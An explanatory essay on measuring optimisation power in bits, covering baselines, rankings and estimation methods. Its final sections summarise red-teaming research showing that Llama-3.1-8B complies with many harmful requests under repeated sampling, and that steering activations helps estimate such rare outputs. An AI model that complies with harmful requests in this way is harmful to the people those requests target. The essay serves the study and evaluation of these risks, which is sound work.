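# Measuring optimisation power in bits, and why "work done" can mislead as a metric

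## What it means to measure optimisation in bits

Optimisation power measures how far a process has steered events towards the results it favours. The process may be a person, a company, a computer program or natural selection, as long as someone can rank the results from worse to better. Optimisation power is expressed in bits, the unit engineers use for information, and the score is higher when a result at least as good would have been less likely without the process. The score is 2 bits if that probability was one in four, and about 20 bits if it was one in a million.

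### The ingredients and the formula

Calculating a score first requires an outcome space and a ranking. The outcome space is the set of results that count as possible, such as every legal final position in a game of chess or every sum an investor might hold at the end of the year. The ranking orders those results from worse to better, either as the process itself would order them or as the person measuring would. It shows which of two results is better, but not by how much.

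The last ingredient is the baseline, the probability each outcome would have had if the process had not acted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later restatement of the measure, calls this the "default distribution". The baseline can be what an observer would expect if nobody acted, or what would follow from some standard action. People disagree about which baseline suits a given case, and the choice can change the score a great deal.

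With these in place, the definition takes one line:

bits achieved = −log₂ (baseline probability of a result at least as good as the one reached)

The calculation adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one reached, including that outcome itself. In a space of a billion equally likely outcomes, even a terrible one has a one-in-a-billion chance, so the improbability of the exact result is not evidence of steering. By contrast, few outcomes match or beat a good result, so their combined probability is small.

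Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, ranked from X0 (worst) to X7 (best), each with a baseline probability of 1/8. A process that brings about X6 has hit a target of two outcomes, X6 and X7. The baseline probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, so the process has exerted −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of optimisation.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits achieved |
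|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The lowest possible score is zero, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst one. The highest possible score depends on how improbable the best outcome is, and in this example it is 3 bits. A process that does no steering, and draws its outcome from the baseline, still averages about 1.1 bits, so a single score of 1 or 2 bits is weak evidence of steering.

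Counting outcomes works only because the eight are equally likely. If X7 had a baseline probability of 1/2 and the other seven shared the rest equally, reaching X7 would score 1 bit instead of 3, and reaching X6 would score about 0.8. The outcomes and their order would be the same, but these scores would be lower because X7 would happen half the time without the process.

### Why a logarithm

One reason to use a logarithm is that the numbers are so large. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and *Introduction to abstract entropy* (Altair, 2022) gives the base-two logarithm of that figure as about 65.2. If the baseline is a random scramble, a solved cube therefore scores about 65.2 bits. If positions are ranked by how many quarter turns they are from solved, a cube one turn away scores about 61.5 bits, because 13 positions are at least as good: the solved one and the twelve that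 are one turn from it. These scores are easier to handle than fractions with twenty-digit denominators, and many targets make up a far smaller fraction of the possible outcomes than this one.

Each additional bit also halves the target. Going from 2 bits to 3 narrows it from the top quarter of the baseline to the top eighth, and going from 40 to 41 halves it again. The forty-first bit may be worth a great deal to the person who gets it, or almost nothing, because the ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

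The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so bits also add across tasks that are independent under the baseline. Suppose a process hits a target with baseline probability 1/4 in one such task and a target with baseline probability 1/8 in another. The baseline probability of doing at least this well in both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which gives 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits from the first task and 3 from the second.

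The scores of independent tasks add up only if a joint result counts as "at least as good" when it is at least as good in each task. A ranking that lets a gain in one task make up for a loss in the other gives a different answer. Suppose a process reaches X6 in one copy of the eight-outcome example and X7 in a second copy, and joint results are ranked by the total of the two index numbers. X7 in the first and X6 in the second now ties with the result reached, so three of the 64 joint outcomes are at least as good instead of two, and the score drops from 5 bits to about 4.4.

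### Ashby and selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), treated selection as a quantity of information. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he argued that possible answers are easy to produce and that the hard part is choosing among them. A doodling child may write a correct trigonometric equation of 13 symbols. If each symbol could have been any of 50, then 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby estimated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that code more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the air and the child produce false equations just as readily. With mathematical experience, the child stops producing the false ones and, in Ashby's view, becomes less productive and more selective.

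He illustrates how to count selection with the example of choosing a plumber. He knows of two, Brown and Green, so settling on Green is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Both have picked out the same plumber, but the amounts differ because they depend on the set each person was choosing from. Likewise, a result can be scored in bits achieved only relative to an outcome space and a baseline.

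Ashby also distinguished the size of a selection from the time it takes. He imagined a problem with a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values. Selecting one combination requires about 6,644 bits of selection by any method. A searcher who must test whole combinations, one per second, would need a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. If the searcher can settle each component separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which take a little over a day.

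### Yudkowsky's proposal

In Ashby's problems, a state is either an acceptable solution or not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, used a full ranking of states in two 2008 posts, neither of which mentions Ashby. He was trying to explain what he meant by intelligence, and wanted a way to describe what a mind achieves regardless of how it works.

Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (2008) starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms are vehicles, and most of those that are vehicles are worse than the Corolla. For example, nearly every way of rearranging the air conditioner's parts produces a car without air conditioning. Faster and safer cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but it is still highly optimised because only a minute share of the possible arrangements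 are as good or better.

In the later post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky explained the calculation at more length. The score is the base-two logarithm of the total number of states divided by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved. Counting states this way treats them all as equally likely, but he also allowed for a weighted measure, which he described as the probabilities that would hold without optimisation. To show why a logarithm is needed, he noted that someone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. He did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and intended the measure as an ideal that practical estimates could approximate.

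Yudkowsky also read the score as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by so good a result if no optimiser were present. He concluded that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisers. A commenter under the post objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about statistical significance. Evidence for an optimiser depends on how probable the actual result is with one present, compared with how probable it is without one. If any optimiser that might be present would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though the baseline gives only one chance in 1,024 of doing so well. The objection is right. Bits still measure how a result compares with the baseline, but an observer who wants to infer an optimiser also needs some idea of what it would score.

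### Entropy and the switch

Claude Shannon defined entropy in the 1940s as the average number of bits needed to identify which outcome has occurred. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) explains that identifying an outcome with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The average over all outcomes is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Altair also uses a switch to show that information depends on what other states are possible. If the switch is on in half of a system's possible states, it holds one bit; if it is on in all of them, it holds zero.

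Yudkowsky noticed that his measure of optimisation looks like an entropy. *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with a switch that saves the world if it is at 1 and destroys it if it is at 0. Nobody knows its position until someone forces it to 1. This removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy does not fall, so a bit of entropy must go somewhere else, for instance into a single photon of waste heat. People care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so disorder has fallen relative to their preferences. On Yudkowsky's account, optimisation is possible only because preferences divide the world into some variables that matter and many that can absorb the waste, so someone who cared equally about every photon could not optimise.

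The comparison explains how things can get better in a world where total entropy does not fall, but the two quantities are still different. Forcing the switch to 0 instead of 1 has the same physical effect, removing one bit of uncertainty and releasing one photon. Yet forcing it to 1 achieves one bit of optimisation, while forcing it to 0 achieves none, because 0 destroys the world and every possible outcome is at least as good as that. The same reservation applies to *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, which frames optimisation as a reduction of entropy and gives the example of a builder who turns materials that might have lain anywhere into the one house on the architect's plans. A landslide that sweeps all the materials into the same pit also narrows the possibilities, so a ranking of outcomes is needed to distinguish the builder from the landslide.

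A related quantity, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). Let P describe the coin that lands heads nine times in ten and Q a fair coin. The divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. The divergence of Q from P is about 0.74 bits, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state which distribution comes first. The value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Like entropy, KL divergence does not depend on preferences. A coin with the same bias towards tails also has a divergence of about 0.53 bits from a fair coin, whichever side a gambler has backed.

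### Bits achieved, effort and displacement

"Work done" can refer to the effort a process uses or to how much it changes, but *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* uses "work" for how good a result the process attains. A machine that solves scrambled Rubik's Cubes illustrates the difference. It achieves 65.2 bits for every cube it solves, because a random scramble has a 1 in 2^65.2 chance of leaving the cube solved. Effort is the turns, seconds or electricity the machine uses, and a less efficient machine may use ten times as much to solve the same cube. Displacement is how far the machine moves the probabilities of the final positions away from the baseline. A machine that always leaves the cube in one particular position, as far from solved as a cube can be, causes the same 65.2 bits of displacement as the solver but achieves 0 bits.

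## Choosing the outcomes, the ranking and the baseline

Two people can calculate very different scores for the same machine solving the same problem if they choose different outcome spaces, rankings or baselines. A poor choice of any of the three can distort the score.

### The outcome space

Suppose a program ranks smaller numbers above larger ones and prints 0. If it can print any non-negative whole number of up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs, and 0 scores 33.2 bits if the baseline makes them all equally likely. If it can print up to twenty digits, 0 scores 66.4 bits. The score is higher because there are more worse outputs, even though printing 0 is just as easy.

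Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on early discussions of the measure, raised this objection, and the printer example is the mathematician Stuart Armstrong's version of it. Tyler's own example was a search for the smallest prime above a million. The answer is 1,000,003 whether the search stops at a billion or a trillion, but the higher limit adds about 10 bits to the score. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tyler also considered the search for a program that compresses the human genome. He thought it probably makes no difference whether the search covers all programs under 1 gigabyte or under 10. If the shortest working program ranks highest and every program is equally likely, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits for the same answer.

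One remedy is to compare processes only on a single fixed space. If a second program prints 7, eight numbers are at least as good as its result, including 7 itself, so it scores 3 bits less than the program that prints 0. This gap is the same on the ten-digit and twenty-digit printers, because all the added numbers are worse than both results. But the second program's score is 91% of the first's on the ten-digit printer and 95% on the twenty-digit one. A difference of 3 bits is therefore a sound comparison on a fixed space, but a ratio such as "twice as much optimisation" mostly reflects how many bad outcomes someone included.

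A fixed space doesn't help with processes that do different jobs, since a chess program and a railway timetable planner have no outcomes in common. It can also hide differences between methods. Another commenter imagined two programs that look for the highest point in a landscape. One only walks uphill, and the other can search a mountain range. On a single hill they reach the same summit and get the same score, but in a range the first gets stuck on a lower peak. He suggested averaging scores over a class of landscapes, which separates the two programs, although someone still has to choose the class.

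Another remedy is to give the extra outcomes less weight. Suppose the baseline gives one-digit numbers a total probability of 1/2, two-digit numbers 1/4, three-digit numbers 1/8 and so on. Then 0 has a probability of about 1/20 and scores about 4.3 bits, whether the printer stops at ten digits or at twenty. Weights like these also work when the outcome space has no upper limit, where outcomes can't all be equally likely. Tyler's objection therefore applies mainly to equal weights.

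An outcome space can also be too coarse. If the only outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy", a robot that pushes everything under the bed may score as well as one that puts everything away. Extra detail does no harm. For example, splitting each outcome according to where a speck of dust lands changes no scores, provided the new outcomes are ranked equally and their baseline probabilities add up to that of the original outcome. It is therefore safer to start with a detailed space and rank outcomes equally when the differences between them don't matter.

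### The ranking

The process's own ranking is more useful for predicting what it will do, and the measurer's is more useful for deciding whether to pay for it. The two rankings can give opposite scores. In the eight-outcome example, a process that aims for X0 and reaches it scores 3 bits on its own ranking and 0 bits on the ranking that puts X7 at the top.

Any ranking has to be consistent. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky mentions that one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. If a ranking is circular like this, we can't list the outcomes "at least as good" as the one reached, so we can't calculate a score.

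A more serious problem is that anyone can choose the ranking after seeing the result. Every possible sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so someone who ranks the observed sequence first can credit the coin with 30 bits. The same trick works for a landslide or a spilled drink. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a comment under the post that, without some limit on which preferences are plausible, any behaviour can count as optimising something. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

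Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal has to shorten the description of what happens. Naming one sequence of 30 flips as the goal takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips themselves, so the goal explains nothing. If the same sequence then comes up nine more times, reporting all the flips takes 300 bits, while naming the sequence once and adding that it repeats takes little more than 30. In his reply to Hanson, he said that most things it is useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them, and that things of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. In practice, this means inferring the ranking from some of the evidence and calculating the score on the rest.

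But a short description may not need a goal. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads" and predicts just as much. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore adds a second condition, that no description without the goal is better. Describing something by its goal is useful when an observer can predict the result but not the steps. For example, a spectator who cannot guess the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can still predict that it will win.

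### Which systems deserve a score

Even a sensible ranking can give a high score to something that doesn't seem to steer outcomes. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known example in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), and credited the idea to his fellow researcher Abram Demski. If an open bottle of water had a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being full after a year, a cap that kept the water in would score about 10 bits. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it.

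Filan accepted that Yudkowsky's second condition rules out the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser of water in bottles". But the condition made him uneasy, because someone with a program's source code may be able to predict everything the program does without mentioning goals, and he still wanted to call some such programs optimisers. He also offered his liver as a harder case. It is too complicated for a short mechanical description, and without it he would earn far less money, yet it would be wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. He concluded that a good definition should depend on how a system works inside, so that people could recognise an optimiser without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he knew of no such definition.

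Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, even if it is disturbed on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the right answer. Builders working from a plan are another example, because they rebuild a wall if someone removes it overnight. A satellite doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

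The bottle cap fails this test. If someone loosens the cap or tips out some of the water, nothing in the bottle reverses the change. The liver also fails when the outcome is money, because it would not refill an account that a thief had emptied. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. That cap would pass, because it would stay on in many situations where an ordinary cap would come off.

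Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimising system. The ball recovers from a push, but a barrier stops it. If a robot in the valley is trying to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with the barrier as well. His definition therefore allows for degrees, but they depend on how many kinds of disturbance the result survives, whereas bits depend on how improbable the result was.

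A bottle cap's score can still be correct as a record of how much difference the cap made on one occasion. But the score is no reason to expect the same result if circumstances change, which is usually what people want to know when they ask how powerful an optimiser is. It therefore makes sense to apply the disturbance test before crediting a system with steering. The test does not settle how to define optimisation, and *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, still treats a formal definition as one of the group's core research problems.

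### The baseline

People often explain the baseline as what would happen at random, and say that a 20-bit result would take about a million random tries. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong asked what exactly "a million random tries" means. People use at least three answers: treating all outcomes as equally likely, asking what would happen if the process did nothing, or including every other known cause of the result.

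Treating every outcome as equally likely requires the least knowledge. It suits a shuffled pack of cards or a scrambled Rubik's Cube, where nothing favours one arrangement over another. Elsewhere, the score depends on how the measurer lists the outcomes. For example, three coin flips can be ranked by the number of heads. If the outcomes are the eight possible sequences, three heads scores 3 bits. If the outcomes are the four possible totals (0, 1, 2 or 3 heads) and the measurer treats those as equally likely, three heads scores only 2 bits.

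Treating all outcomes as equally likely also ignores the starting point. Suppose two people each end the year with $1 million. The first began with $1,000, and the second began with $1 million and left it alone. If every whole-dollar sum up to $10 million is equally likely, both score about 0.15 bits. If the baseline is instead what would have happened if each person had done nothing, the second scores close to zero and the first scores many bits, since $1,000 left alone almost never becomes $1 million in a year.

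A reply under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the do-nothing baseline to measure a robot that tidies rooms. The owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. This baseline fits the ordinary question of what difference the robot made. It also gives almost no weight to absurd outcomes, such as ones that break the laws of physics, however many are listed.

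The owner still has to consider what else might tidy the room. Suppose a cleaner comes on half of all days. The baseline probability of a tidy room is then at least 1/2, so the robot scores at most 1 bit. An owner who forgot about the cleaner would report 11 bits, at least 10 too many. If a process scores high but removing it would change little, the baseline may have left out another cause.

How much to include in the baseline is a matter of judgement. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to include their own abilities, so they give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress partly because they counted only what machines could do beyond what humans find easy.

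An exchange in the comments under the same post shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Toby described two tasks, each with an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must match. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits on a baseline that treats every sequence as equally likely. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see the short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who could only try random sequences and learn whether each one passed. On a baseline that favours sequences which short programs can produce, the first task would score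 very few bits.

A baseline must leave out the process being measured. For example, one program plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. Someone who includes that program in the baseline will expect its results and so give it a score of zero. Yudkowsky, however, regards it as the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, and considers it irrelevant that its play is deterministic.

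### A crater and a rocket

Alex Altair worked through two examples on an imaginary planet, Dynasys, where fog hides the surface. In the first, space probes land all over the planet, and most roll a long way and end up close together. The planet turns out to be covered in huge craters. Altair ranks lower positions as better, so the bottom of a crater is best.

The score depends on whether the baseline includes the crater. Suppose a probe could come to rest in any of 1,000 patches of ground, one of which is at the bottom of the crater. An observer who knows nothing about the terrain might give every patch the same probability, so reaching the bottom would score about 10 bits. An observer who knows about the crater might expect the probe to reach the bottom 95% of the time, so the same result would score about 0.07 bits. The first score measures the effect of having a crater there instead of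 some other landscape, while the second measures only what the probe adds once the crater is there.

In Altair's second example, a rocket carries samples from Dynasys back to Earth. Any outcome with the samples safely on Earth ranks at the top, and all the others tie for last. He describes several possible baselines, each of which builds in more knowledge than the one before:

- The samples could end up anywhere in a region of space that contains both planets. If the region is a sphere with a radius of 100 million kilometres, Earth fills about one part in 4 trillion of it, and a successful return scores about 42 bits.
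- The rocket's fuel releases a known amount of energy, and all outcomes that release that much are equally likely.
- The rocket follows some orbit that has this energy and passes through the launch site, and all such orbits are equally likely. If one in a million of them reached Earth, a successful return would score about 20 bits.

These figures are only illustrative, but they follow Altair's pattern that success becomes less surprising as the observer assumes more. None of these baselines is wrong. The first assumes nothing about where the samples might go, while the last assumes an unguided rocket with the same fuel. An engineer would choose the last one to measure what the guidance system contributes. A score for the rocket is of little use unless its baseline is stated.

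### Removing the process from the picture

All of these baselines assume that the measurer can describe the world without the process. Armstrong pointed out a difficulty with this assumption. An outcome is a final state of the whole world, which includes whether the process exists. In the eight-outcome example, the claim that the outcomes are equally likely is therefore about eight worlds without the process. If the process exists and brings about X6, the only possible world is X6 with the process in it. To calculate a score, the measurer has to treat that world as the same outcome as X6 without the process. But "the same apart from the process" is hard to define, because the process may have changed much of the rest of the world, and because some of the worlds needed for the comparison, such as X0 with the process in it, could never occur.

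Armstrong suggested grouping worlds together and ignoring some of their differences. This is easy for the robot, because a tidy room counts as tidy whether or not there is a robot in it. Grouping is harder if the ranking depends on things the process brings with it, such as the electricity it uses or the space it takes up. A commenter suggested measuring the process's possible outputs instead of the final states of the world. That works well for the number printer, where only the output matters, but less well for the rocket, because people care where the samples end up and not which commands the rocket's computer sends.

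Demski questions how the measurer knows what to remove. He discusses Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route is fast enough, getting there scores about 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport but keep everything he knows about the city. Demski argues that Yudkowsky can do this only if he has already identified his friend as an agent, so the measure can be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one.

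The objection is correct, but it matters only when the person using the measure doesn't already know which object to remove. The owner of a tidying robot does know, but someone searching a large computer program for hidden optimisers would have to find one before they could calculate its score in bits.

*Draft: The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023) describes a possible way to search for an optimiser, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A researcher would start with a grid that reliably moves up some ranking, change a few cells, run it again and see whether the improvement disappears. If it does, the optimiser is probably in those cells. Some optimisers have no particular location, though. If someone destroyed any one square mile of life on Earth, the surrounding life would eventually fill it in again. The method can also mislead, because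 a change might create a new pattern that travels across the grid and destroys an optimiser elsewhere. The researcher doesn't need to know where the optimiser is beforehand, but does need a ranking.

### Whether the score depends on the observer

In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that the score seems to depend on what the observer knows. If optimisation is measured by surprise, then learning how an agent works should make its results less optimised. A programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows what result it will reach would have to say that it isn't optimising at all.

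Altair replied that the surprise is what someone would feel if they believed no optimiser was present, and that the observer doesn't have to believe this. The programmer can know exactly what the algorithm will do and still ask how likely such a good result would have been without it. Baker objected that to someone who knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimiser. Altair then distinguished the measure from the definition. On his definition, optimisation happens when a system moves up a ranking, and bits measure how much of it has happened, just as length measures an object without defining it. Another commenter thought the comparison failed because length belongs to the object itself, while a baseline probability exists only in someone's mind.

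The tidying robot's score of 11 bits can change as the observer learns more about the room, but not as they learn more about the robot, because the baseline describes the room without it. If the owner lowers the estimated chance of the room being tidy without the robot from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. So Altair's reply answers Baker's complaint about knowledge of the optimiser, but two observers who disagree about the room without the robot will still report different scores. The commenter who proposed the robot also suggested replacing the observers' opinions with a controlled experiment that records what happens to the same messy room with and without the robot.

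## Calculating or estimating the number of bits

Once a measurer has chosen the outcome space, ranking and baseline, they can calculate the number of bits from the baseline probability of a result at least as good as the one reached. In small or orderly problems, they can work out this probability exactly. In most others they have to estimate it, and simple estimation methods need more computation as the number of bits rises.

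### Exact counting

Suppose the baseline is 20 flips of a fair coin, and sequences with more heads rank higher. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences. Only one has 20 heads, so a process that produces it scores exactly 20 bits. To score a result of 15 heads, we count every sequence with 15 or more. Adding the combinations for 15 through 20 heads gives 15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700 sequences. That is about 2% of the total, so 15 heads scores about 5.6 bits.

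We can sometimes count outcomes exactly without listing them all. A hundred dice can land in about 10⁷⁸ ways, but their total is always between 100 and 600. A program can count the ways one die can reach each total, then add the other dice one at a time and update the counts. It never has to store more than 501 counts. This works because each die adds to the total separately. The quality of a play isn't a sum of separate scores for each letter, so we can't use this method to count how many rearrangements of its letters are as good as Shakespeare.

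When outcomes vary continuously, *Measuring Optimization Power* replaces the count with an integral. If the baseline is a bell curve, for example, a result three standard deviations above the average has a tail probability of 0.00135 and scores 9.5 bits.

### Sampling the baseline

A measurer who can't count the outcomes may still be able to simulate the baseline. They draw N results from it and count the "hits", which are results at least as good as the one reached. If there are k hits, the estimated score is log₂(N/k) bits.

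The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of hits. Ten hits in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 10 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9.1 to 11 bits. A hundred hits narrow the margin to about 0.3 bits either way, whatever the score.

Hits become rarer as the score rises. A measurer needs 10 × 2²⁰, or about 10.5 million, draws to expect ten hits on a 20-bit result. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws, so a 30-bit result needs about 10.7 billion. At a million draws per second, finding ten random scrambles that solve a Rubik's Cube would take about 14 million years.

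If there are no hits, the formula gives an infinite score, but the draws support only a lower bound. If the true probability were more than 3 in a million, a million draws would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time. A million draws without a hit therefore support a score of at least 18.3 bits at 95% confidence. For N draws without a hit, the bound is about log₂(N/3) bits. The same result is consistent with a true score of 19 bits or 1,900.

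### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a smaller probability by drawing samples from a different distribution in which hits are common. To correct for the change, each hit gets a weight of its probability under the baseline divided by its probability under the new distribution.

The probability of a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row can also be estimated by flipping a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The biased coin produces 20 heads in about 12% of attempts, so a thousand attempts give about 122 hits. A fair coin is less likely to produce this sequence by a factor of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, so each hit has a weight of about 0.0000078. Multiplying the hit rate of 0.122 by this weight gives about 1 in a million, which is the correct probability for a fair coin. Estimating it by flipping a fair coin would take millions of attempts instead of a thousand.

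The new distribution may miss some of the ways to succeed. Suppose 20 tails ranks as high as 20 heads. The correct score is then 19 bits, but the biased coin will almost never land tails 20 times, so the estimate will be 20. Importance sampling is still correct on average, but only because of a very rare draw with an enormous weight. In practice, the measurer won't see that draw and will report too many bits.

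Researchers have recently used this method on language models, because a response that occurs once in a million tries matters when a model answers billions of requests. The calculation is the same as for optimisation. The model's ordinary behaviour is the baseline, and the researchers estimate the probability of a response that meets some standard, even if the standard is a bad one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing only one response per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely response, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests. They then altered the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to a response)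 to make compliance more likely, sampled from the altered models and reweighted the results. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

This check is limited because 10,000 ordinary responses reveal little about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million, or 22.9 bits. For a paraphrase of the request, it was 28%, or 1.8 bits. The first figure depends entirely on importance sampling, but even a large error in it would leave a wide gap between the two. The baseline here includes the request, so a score for a model's response means little without the request's exact wording.

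Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They first generated 4.2 million stories by ordinary sampling. They then used about the same amount of computation to run a method that repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, writes a new ending and tends to keep the harder versions. After reweighting, this method gave estimates for probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach. However, running it for twice as long changed some of the estimates for the rarest text by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues therefore trust those estimates only to about an order of magnitude, or 3.3 bits.

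Many of the "hardest" stories were nonsense, including one that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The readability formula ranks such text above difficult but sensible prose. Scoring a writer by that ranking would mean counting the nonsense as "at least as good", which would lower the writer's score.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the probability of scoring at least 100 in a game is the probability of reaching 50, multiplied by the probability of reaching 70 among the results that reached 50, and so on up to 100. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the total number of bits is the sum of the bits for each step.

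In the usual version, a program draws perhaps 1,000 candidates from the baseline and sets the first threshold so that half of them pass. It discards the rest and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then makes random changes to the candidates, following the baseline's probabilities but rejecting any change that takes a candidate below the threshold. The program repeats this with a higher threshold until it reaches the target. Each round adds one bit, so a 20-bit result takes about 20 rounds of 1,000 candidates, plus the computation for the random changes. Plain sampling would need about 10.5 million draws to get ten hits.

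Splitting needs a ranking with steps between failure and success, so it doesn't help with a combination lock, where every wrong combination is equally bad. Dorman and colleagues point out that their method has a similar problem with properties that most responses lack, and recommend finding a related score that rises more smoothly. The random changes also have to be large enough. Otherwise, the candidates in later rounds will be near-copies of a few early survivors, and the estimate will depend on which ones happened to survive.

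### Extending the tail

Measurers can also fit a curve to the results they have and extend it to results they haven't seen. This takes little effort, but the number of bits depends heavily on the curve's shape. A result six standard deviations above average scores 29.9 bits if the baseline is a bell curve, but only 10.1 bits if it is an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. A few hundred ordinary draws may show which of these two shapes is right, but they can't rule out a curve that looks like a bell in the middle and has a longer tail further out.

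Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from only the highest values in their sample. For each of many prompts, they measure the probability that a model gives a particular dangerous response. They then take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that in theory they fall on a straight line, and extend the line. In one test, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the fraction of prompts that would push this probability above a chosen level, when that fraction was too small to measure directly from the sample. Their forecasts missed by an average factor of six or seven, or about 2.5 to 2.8 bits. A curve fitted to all the prompts missed by 11 to 13 bits.

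These results support modest extrapolation, but they don't justify extending a line from 1,000 draws to a 65-bit result. The tests went at most three orders of magnitude (about 10 bits) beyond the sample, and they drew the sample and the later prompts from the same source. A line fitted to ten points also varies from sample to sample.

### Comparing the methods

Comparing estimation methods fairly requires knowing the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, obtained them by brute force for three small models. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight sources, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and measured how often it predicted a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, or 16.6 to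 29.9 bits. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the token.

Two kinds of importance sampling did best. The one that changed the probability of each input token separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that accounted for interactions between tokens worked better on the larger models. The best extrapolation method split each set of activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning tens of thousands of samples into billions of artificial ones. A simpler method based on a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

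Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from an input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives that code's probability immediately.

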